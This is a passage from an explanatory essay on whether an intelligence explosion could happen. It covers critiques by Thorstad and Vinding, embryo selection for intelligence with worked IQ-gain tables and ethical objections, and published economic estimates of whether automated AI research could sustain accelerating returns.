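In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof, because the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time needs strong evidence. He gives reasons to expect growth to slow instead: good ideas become harder to find, some part of the process becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources run short. Exponential improvements in hardware have also brought only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. He finds that Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments don't overcome these doubts.

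Each of these reasons has a standard reply, but some replies are stronger than others. A closed loop can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as r is above 1, and physical limits may lie far above the human level. The hardware argument has the same problem of scale as Chollet's linear science. The bottleneck argument is harder to answer. The usual reply is that AI will eventually do the slow tasks too, but that prediction needs a separate defense.

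Who bears the burden of proof depends on what people consider normal. Sustained acceleration would be extraordinary compared with the past 150 years of steady growth in rich countries, but it might not be compared with the past 10,000 years, for which the early data are poor. A confident prediction that AI research will fizzle also needs evidence, because it assumes the loop gain will stay below 1.

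Thorstad's demand is most reasonable when the predicted acceleration is long, since today's measurements can't show how a loop will behave many doublings later. But a thousandfold increase takes only ten doublings, and predicting that much requires less evidence than predicting growth up to the limits of physics. Even a short burst could be an intelligence explosion if the technology being improved were intelligence itself.

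### The economy as the system that improves itself

Hanson, Chollet and Thorstad all doubt that one part of the world can improve itself without the rest. This doubt is central to the view of Magnus Vinding, the philosopher who wrote *Reflections on Intelligence*. He defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve goals, and holds that most of this ability in humans lies in a vast collection of tools, skills and institutions. No single mind can make a modern computer, because that takes mines, power stations, chemical plants and thousands of specialists, who depend on other specialists in turn. Vinding therefore sees the whole economy as the system that improves itself, as it has for centuries. In his view, AI would join that process as one more set of tools.

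This explains why Engelbart's laboratory, which got almost everything it used from outside, could not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. It also explains why growth has generally been gradual, since an advance in one industry cannot have its full effect until other industries advance too.

But drawing the boundary around the whole economy changes both parts of the test. Almost all inputs then come from inside it, except natural resources and people, whose numbers no longer grow when output rises. The returns to effort become an average over every industry, including the slowest to improve. They were estimated at about 0.3 for the American economy, compared with 5 for chips. A narrower boundary can therefore raise r but lower f. If machines took over most of the work in a fast-improving field, drawing the boundary around that field would lower f by less, and the average for the whole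 economy would be a poor guide to the field.

In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that an AI would remain dependent on the wider economy. Humans once depended on the same ecology as chimpanzees, but that didn't limit them to the growth rate of the chimpanzees' food supply. A sufficiently capable AI might design its own biological or molecular machinery and stop needing most of what the economy produces. If that happened, it would completely answer Vinding, but the argument assumes an AI already far more capable than people, and the dispute is about how an AI would become that capable.

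A part of the economy can also outgrow the rest for years while still depending on it. Suppose a sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and grows by 50 percent a year while everything else grows by 3 percent. After about 12 years, it will have grown about 130-fold and will be as large as everything else combined. For most of that time, it can buy what it needs from the rest of the economy, which is much larger, as long as its suppliers can expand quickly enough. Vinding's argument is strongest near the end, when the sector needs more electricity, machinery and materials than the slower industries can provide.

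## Raising human intelligence by biological means

The biological proposal is to improve the brain itself, which Engelbart's tools left unchanged. More intelligent people would do better research on raising intelligence, making the next generation more intelligent still. In *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a commenter adapted Good's argument about machines to people, arguing that because improving people is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent person could produce still better people, leading to an explosion. Others replied that nobody could master every field at once, and that creating a greater intelligence may take resources that no single mind has, just as a wasp far cleverer than all other wasps could still have no way to make a computer.

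For the loop to work, someone has to find a method that raises intelligence, and enough parents have to use it. The children then have to grow up and choose to do research into such methods, and their extra intelligence has to speed up that research.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and doctors can read the DNA of each before choosing which to transfer to the womb. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers compare the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each variant correlates with higher results. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for the variants a person or embryo carries.

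IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If a score explains a share v of the variation in IQ among unrelated people, choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos gives an average gain of

gain = 15 × √(v/2) × b

Here b is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula halves v because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population.

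Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much selecting embryos with a good genetic score might raise IQ. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their result as a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming a standard deviation of 7.5 points between embryos. The formula gives that standard deviation if the score explains half of all variation in IQ. The same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points for the best of a hundred.

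No score came close to that in 2019. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and ranked them with a score that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. The top-ranked embryo gained about 3 points when chosen from ten and about 2.5 when chosen from five, a typical number for one IVF cycle. The table applies the formula to their score, to Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, and to a score that explains 19 percent of the variation, about what one company reported in 2026.

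| Embryos | v = 4.3% | v = 19% | v = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Better scores help more, but v, the share of variation a score predicts, can't exceed the share that genes cause. If genes cause between 50 and 80 percent of the variation, selecting from ten embryos with a perfect score would gain 11.5 to 15 IQ points. Perfecting the score would therefore add only four to eight points per generation for parents with ten embryos, so a loop that improves only the score has very little room to grow.

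These are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. In one example from Karavani and colleagues, parents choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15 percent of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. Scores predict height much better, yet Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the top-scoring child grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of the large families studied.

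### What companies offer

In 2025 the company Nucleus began to offer IQ predictions for embryos. Herasight followed with a predictor that *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) describes as worth 6 to 9 IQ points. In September 2026 Nucleus published a model that, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), explains about 19 percent of the variation within families. The model projects a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random would gain half of that, or about 7.2 points.

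*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, argues for a lower limit: even the best possible score of the usual kind would explain only 14 percent of the variation within families, enough to gain 6 points by choosing among ten embryos. The two figures may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the 14 percent refers to results on actual tests, which contain random error. If error accounts for 40 percent of the variation in results, the same score explains about 23 percent of the variation in underlying ability.

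Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry, not on children whose parents had used the service. An American advertising watchdog concluded in September 2026 that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

IVF also loses embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses in two groups of patients using the genetic scores available in 2016. The losses cut the gain from about 3 IQ points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other.

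### Several generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would repeat embryo selection many times before anyone is born. Technicians would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Shulman first described the method in its current form in 2009, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. He and Bostrom assumed that the eggs and sperm would take six months or less to mature in each round.

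Ten rounds at 11.5 points each would add 115 points, but the real total would be lower because each round uses up some of the variation. Shulman and Bostrom expected simple selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes". IQ scores this high are hard to interpret because IQ describes a person's rank in the population. Only about one person in 80 billion would have an IQ of 200, so no test can measure it. Genetic scores built from ordinary people's genomes may also stop being predictive so far outside the range of the data.

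Cattle breeders have much the same plan. *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* explains that pregnancy and the wait for sexual maturity still keep cattle generations years long. Breeding in the laboratory would avoid both delays. Biologists have made eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but doing the same in humans is the main technical obstacle. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs another way, by placing skin-cell nuclei in donated eggs, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of the first embryos from iterated selection. At that cost, the embryos might have to come from shared donors and be unrelated to the parents who raise them.

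### Editing genes and wiring brains

Selection can only recombine variants that the parents or donors already have. Gene editing changes the DNA itself, so it could add rare variants or new ones. But each edit would add very little intelligence, and editors would need to know which variants cause the effect. A polygenic score doesn't need this information, because it works just as well with a marker that has no effect itself but tends to be inherited along with the real cause. Editing that marker would achieve nothing. Every edit also risks damage elsewhere in the genome. The first children from edited embryos were born in China in 2018, after a researcher tried to make them resistant to HIV. Their births showed that edited embryos can develop into living children, but did not test enhancement.

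Writing a whole genome from scratch would remove the limit on the number of changes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the cost at about a billion dollars.

Brain-computer interfaces, one of Vinge's routes, would work on adults, which would be a great advantage for a feedback loop because a working scientist could benefit at once. Implants already relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and let paralysed people communicate or move robot arms. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had communicated through an implant at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation.

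These implants restore lost abilities, which is a different task from making a healthy person more intelligent. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubted that interfaces would produce superintelligence because surgery is risky, eyes and ears already carry information into the brain very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also thought that one brain couldn't simply download ideas from another, because each brain represents concepts differently.

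### Four turns in a century

A person needs about 25 years to grow up and train as a researcher, so a feedback loop that relies on embryo selection can complete about four cycles in a century. Suppose all parents choose from ten embryos, lose none of them, and raise their child's expected IQ by 7.2 points through the choice. Children inherit their parents' gains, so the average rises by the same amount in every generation even if the technology never improves. The table shows how many people would have an IQ above 145 on today's scale if the standard deviation stays at 15 points.

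| Year in which the generation starts research | Average IQ | People above 145 (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 | 4 |
| 50 | 114 | 15 |
| 75 | 122 | 44 |
| 100 | 129 | 104 |

A modest rise in average intelligence greatly increases the number of exceptional people. If embryo selection were used for every birth and never failed, the first generation would have about four times as many people with IQs above 145. If research effort rose in proportion to that number, it would double about every 15 years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it has to double every 13 years just to keep American growth steady, so selection would not quite maintain the present rate of progress. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF is unlikely ever to account for much more than 10 percent of the American population. If selection were used for one birth in ten, the first generation would have about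 a third more people above 145.

Laboratory iteration changes the gain from each turn of the loop far more than it changes the turn's length. Ten generations of ordinary breeding take about 250 years, while ten laboratory rounds might take five. The resulting child still needs 25 years to become a researcher, so a full turn takes 30 years and only three fit in a century. Even if the laboratory work took no time, each turn would last 25 years. This minimum rules out a mathematical singularity and keeps growth fairly slow. With 25-year turns, if every generation did ten times as much research as the one before, research output would grow by just under 10 percent a year. Output would still increase ten-thousandfold in a century, which some people might call a slow explosion.

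### Would it speed up this research?

*SRG 4* cites work by Robertson and colleagues, who found that among students in the top 1 percent for quantitative ability, differences in test results still predict differences in later career achievement. This is evidence that there is no level above which more ability stops mattering. It is weaker evidence that a whole field would progress faster if everyone in it were more able, because people compete for a limited number of good posts, and that number doesn't grow when all the applicants become cleverer.

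Enhancement research also requires data and time, which intelligence can't easily replace. Karavani and colleagues' score for predicting IQ from DNA needed genomes and test results from 234,569 people. Stem cells take time to mature, and a careful developer has to wait for the first children to grow up before learning whether a method worked. Greater intelligence would still help somewhat, because better statistics can get more out of the same data and a clever experimenter wastes fewer attempts.

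The loop also supplies only a small share of the field's progress. Selection replaces one possible child with another whose expected score is higher, without adding people, so the loop contributes only the difference between the two. Suppose 10 percent of the people in the field are enhanced, and each gets 50 percent more done. The field then moves 5 percent faster and gains about 15 months of progress over 25 years. Enhanced people may also prefer other work. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) raised the possibility that iterated selection would bring artificial general intelligence sooner, in which case much of the new talent would leave the biological loop for a different one.

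Average intelligence test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that pace, scores would rise 30 points in a century, about as much as in the last table. American growth did not accelerate over this period, and research productivity fell sharply. Researchers disagree about what caused the rise in scores, but possible causes include better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families. The comparison with selection is rough, since growth might have slowed without the higher scores, and some of the gain may reflect skill at tests more than general ability. Still, anyone who expects selection to start an intelligence explosion needs to explain why a similar rise in measured intelligence did not.

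### Objections

Selection might not do what parents want. Genes associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with higher risks of autism and anorexia, according to Carmi Lab, so parents selecting for IQ might unknowingly select for those risks too. Scores are also much less accurate for people without European ancestry. A UC Davis article quotes Emily Merchant's example of a score for educational attainment that explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, 5 percent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening yet, because there is not enough evidence that it is safe and effective.

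Other critics would object to embryo selection even if it worked perfectly. Early twentieth-century eugenics led to forced sterilisation and mass murder, and many people fear any return to ranking human beings by their heredity. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, worries that some families can buy a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the start of life. Iterated selection would also create and discard many embryos. *Is there a valid ethical objection to the clinical use of in vitro-derived gametes?* reports the concern that selective breeding denies children an open future.

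On the other side, the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents have a duty to select the child with the best prospects. Many people seem willing to consider such selection. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports a survey in which 61 percent of respondents said they would screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

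### A loop or a one-time gain

The case for a loop is that each generation inherits the biological gains of the last, and smarter researchers might move beyond selection to large-scale editing, which could raise intelligence much further. They might also find a treatment that works on adults, which would shorten each round of improvement from decades to the few years a clinical trial takes.

The case for a one-time gain is that growth slows if the method stops improving. In the last table, the number of people above an IQ of 145 rises about 4.3-fold in the first generation but only 2.4-fold in the fourth, which fails the test for a self-sustaining loop. For the loop to pass, each generation would have to improve the method enough to offset the decline, but researchers choosing among ten embryos can add only a few IQ points before they reach the limit set by heredity. Iterated selection could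 produce a much larger jump, but it too depends on the genetic variation among its donors, and on investors and willing parents that the loop doesn't supply.

The second case is better supported. Embryo selection seems to offer a modest gain that families can repeat, while iterated selection might offer a large gain but would take decades to affect research. This judgement would change if a treatment made working scientists measurably better at developing the next treatment. Researchers would then no longer have to wait for children to grow up, and could measure the loop's strength in a controlled trial within a few years.

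## Estimates of whether AI research could sustain itself

AI is the leading candidate for a self-sustaining loop because a company with an AI system that can do AI research can run as many copies as its computers allow and put them to work on the next system. Returns to research effort, r, were about 5 for chips, but people did nearly all the research. Embryo selection would slightly improve researchers who start work 25 years later. In AI research, the product can do the research, so f, the share of the work that the loop supplies, could approach 1. The loop gain, f × r, would then be close to r.

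*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

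### Three loops with different delays

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could improve AI. It could write better software (code, training methods and data), design better chips, or use robots to build more chip factories. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
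|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

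The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already puts its returns at about 1. Better robots or cheaper raw materials would raise those returns. The three researchers estimate a 75 percent chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and a 90 percent chance for all three loops together. These estimates don't account for regulation or war.

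The trillionfold figure for software is the most speculative. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn. Closing that gap accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven come from a guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it. A software loop with r below 1 would delay an explosion without ruling one out, because the chip loops could still accelerate later. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops start up gradually afterwards. Most of the available estimates concern software, since only that loop could run in months on existing computers.

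### Published estimates of the returns in software

Stockfish, the chess program, is the software with the best records. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. They estimated λ, the effect of extra research effort, at 0.39, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 0.48. That makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

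The better method gives an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, which is below the threshold. Dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, far above it, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, but this record doesn't meet the conditions for that shortcut. Tests also mainly use computer time, so the 0.83 describes what developers gain by testing more and may be a poor guide to what they would gain by thinking more.

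Erdil and colleagues had only an average speed of progress, over periods of four to 21 years, for four other kinds of software. They combined these averages with counts of the people publishing in each field and with deliberately vague prior assumptions. Their central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Only the estimate for logic programs has a 90 percent range entirely above 1.

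In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also count published authors as the input. They estimate r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast software efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast the inputs grew, and arrive at a range of 1 to 4. Davidson gives two reasons for lowering such figures. First, growing computing power for experiments contributed to past progress. He thinks this matters less than it might seem to, because the most important experiments are about as large as the training run of the best current model. Companies can't run more of those than before, since the models have grown along with the computers.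 Second, larger computers kept bringing easy improvements that nobody had yet looked for at that scale, an advantage researchers wouldn't have if the hardware stayed fixed. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from data on computer vision and settle on 1.2 after adjustments.

| Estimate | What improves | Input counted | r | Range |
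|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published authors | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published authors | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | Research inputs | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Thinking work only | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

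### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of input measure, as it did for chips. Counting published authors makes the estimate of r too high if their number grew more slowly than the real research effort, as it would if companies stopped publishing.

The estimates also depend on how progress is measured. Most of them track training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. But the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computing power a trained model needs to run, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research improves the two at the same rate. Their calculations assume that doubling training efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers. If doubling it made the researchers only 1.6 times as productive, f would be about 0.68 even with no people involved, and r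 would have to exceed 1.47 for AI research to sustain itself.

Growing hardware is a deeper problem, because some improvements are worth much more on large computers than on small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues on training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Of the 6,930-fold gain they could explain, changes whose value depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 over 11 years for the other changes. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the company has a large enough computer. A feedback loop on fixed hardware would then stall, even though past progress would look impressive.

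This suggests that the historical values of r are too high for a loop without new chips. Software progress could still have been more than 2.6-fold if everyone had kept their 2012 computers, because researchers would have looked for different improvements.

On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use. A more capable system may also do things that no number of weaker ones can, which would make f greater than 1.

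### Capability and efficiency

The standard model treats a better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

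In his model, the number of human researchers and the stock of computers for running AI stay fixed. AI can do some tasks, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements. Let L be the human researchers and X the AI labour, in researcher-equivalents, that the computers can supply. If α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, research output can never exceed either of these limits:

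- L + X
- L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI could do half the tasks and σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most 5.9-fold. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold, but a company could get near that only with enough AI labour. If its computers supply the equivalent of nine times its human staff, output can't rise more than tenfold, however many tasks the AI can do, because the same computers have to cover all of them.

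A lasting acceleration requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the AI labour that the same computers supply and the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli calls these rates the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Both must exceed 1, so rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

### What the data give

Tadepalli combines several estimates and finds that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

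Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50 percent success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that these had doubled every 131 days since 2023. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, he uses 96 tasks that METR had timed with skilled people. He infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs, which a loop on fixed hardware wouldn't have. He calculates capability returns of 3.45.

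That figure depends on very few long tasks, because the 60 percent comes from a curve fitted to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges in the literature.

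| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws that pass, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from past AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80 percent of draws. In 37 percent of draws, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, while the reverse happens in only 7 percent.

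Knowing the speed of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress pass, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. The next table shows the four estimates he combines, with the efficiency returns each would imply alone.

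| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train vision models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first estimate, because it alone measures the cost of running a model, and a sixth to each of the others. Dropping the last estimate would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using only that estimate would rule out an explosion. The main result therefore depends heavily on whether to count improvements that need larger computers, and the weights are a matter of judgement.

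The model assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it doesn't cover full automation. If AI took over those tasks too, the capability condition would no longer matter, and the question would again be whether a single r exceeds 1. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold and its computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how much this would matter. In their model, research combines thinking with computing power, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between those two. Once AI can do all the thinking, the outcome depends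 on σ:

- If σ is above 1, growth accelerates as long as r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of thinking in research must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, growth can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as research advances.

In the middle case, r would have to exceed 3 for AI research to sustain itself, because Ho and Whitfill put computing power at about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves thinking with a weight of one-third. Counting computing power as an input also lowers r, because computing power grew faster than staff. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency progress, r falls to 0.8 and the loop gain to about 0.27.

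Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from AI companies' use of computing power and staff. If computing power and thinking can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of their prices. They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If that estimate is right, a lack of computing power wouldn't stop the loop.

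They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments about as large as the best current models, and counted how many of those a company can run. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, thinking and experiments are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and a larger AI workforce would achieve nothing without more experiments.

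Both answers are based on the same purchases of computing power. It became much cheaper and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like they were substituting it for labor. But models grew so quickly that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They write that if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate the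 price of computing differently.

A σ below 1 could still allow a large temporary speed-up. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if σ is about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If σ were 0.5, and labour and computing power started with equal weight, progress could only double in speed. In the discussion of the post, Davidson accepts an argument against a simple form of strong complementarity, which is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. But he thinks this argument is weaker if research needs experiments near the size of the best models.

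The main reply to this worry is that small experiments may be enough. Researchers already predict how a large model will perform by training a series of much smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that this fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To sustain the loop, better AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller experiments.

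Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same computers can run more of them. This helps with experiments of a given difficulty, but not if researchers always need to test ideas on something close to the best current model, because that model uses the better algorithms too.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, which could help settle whether AI research could sustain itself. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

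### Whether the present loop passes

The estimates so far apply to a time when AI has taken over most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough calculation for the loop as it is now. They measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and use figures in which software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

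Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made the company's research four times as productive over that period, as its staff reported in a survey, productivity rose 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold of 15 percent a point would have taken roughly a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, but also that each point is worth more now than it used to be. They assume r is 1 and don't know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, so the threshold could easily be higher or lower than 15 percent.

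Even if AI research could sustain itself, it might not do so for long. AI could quickly improve the parts of the work where results are easy to check, but not the others. Gains in the easy parts can also be limited. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, even the best AI programmers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when the parts AI hasn't improved start to hold back the rest.

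### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed, is consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The group includes university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It also includes Davidson and Eth, so its conclusion isn't independent of Forethought's work.

They consider several things that could slow the loop. Diminishing returns would probably not stop it, because Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They find the evidence on computing power mixed, for the reasons Whitfill and Wu give. Data could run short, since after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. Models can now also learn by trying problems and checking the answers, but this works better in mathematics and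 programming than in biology, where the checks are slow and expensive. For tasks that resist automation, they have only theoretical results about how fast automation would need to be.

They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation if diminishing returns were the only obstacle. They assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, and they average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months. Those doublings improve software roughly 500-fold, which is well within what Forethought thinks is possible.

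The λ of 1.40 is above the usual limit of 1 and hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. If r stays the same, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.5 lengthens them to more than three and a half years. But the calculation starts at today's pace, and suddenly adding millions of AI researchers might speed up progress immediately.

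Chan and colleagues caution that historical values of r may be too high because computing power was growing at the same time. They add that the equations have been tested on industries that grew by a few percent a year, and may not hold for a workforce that multiplies within months. They also note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

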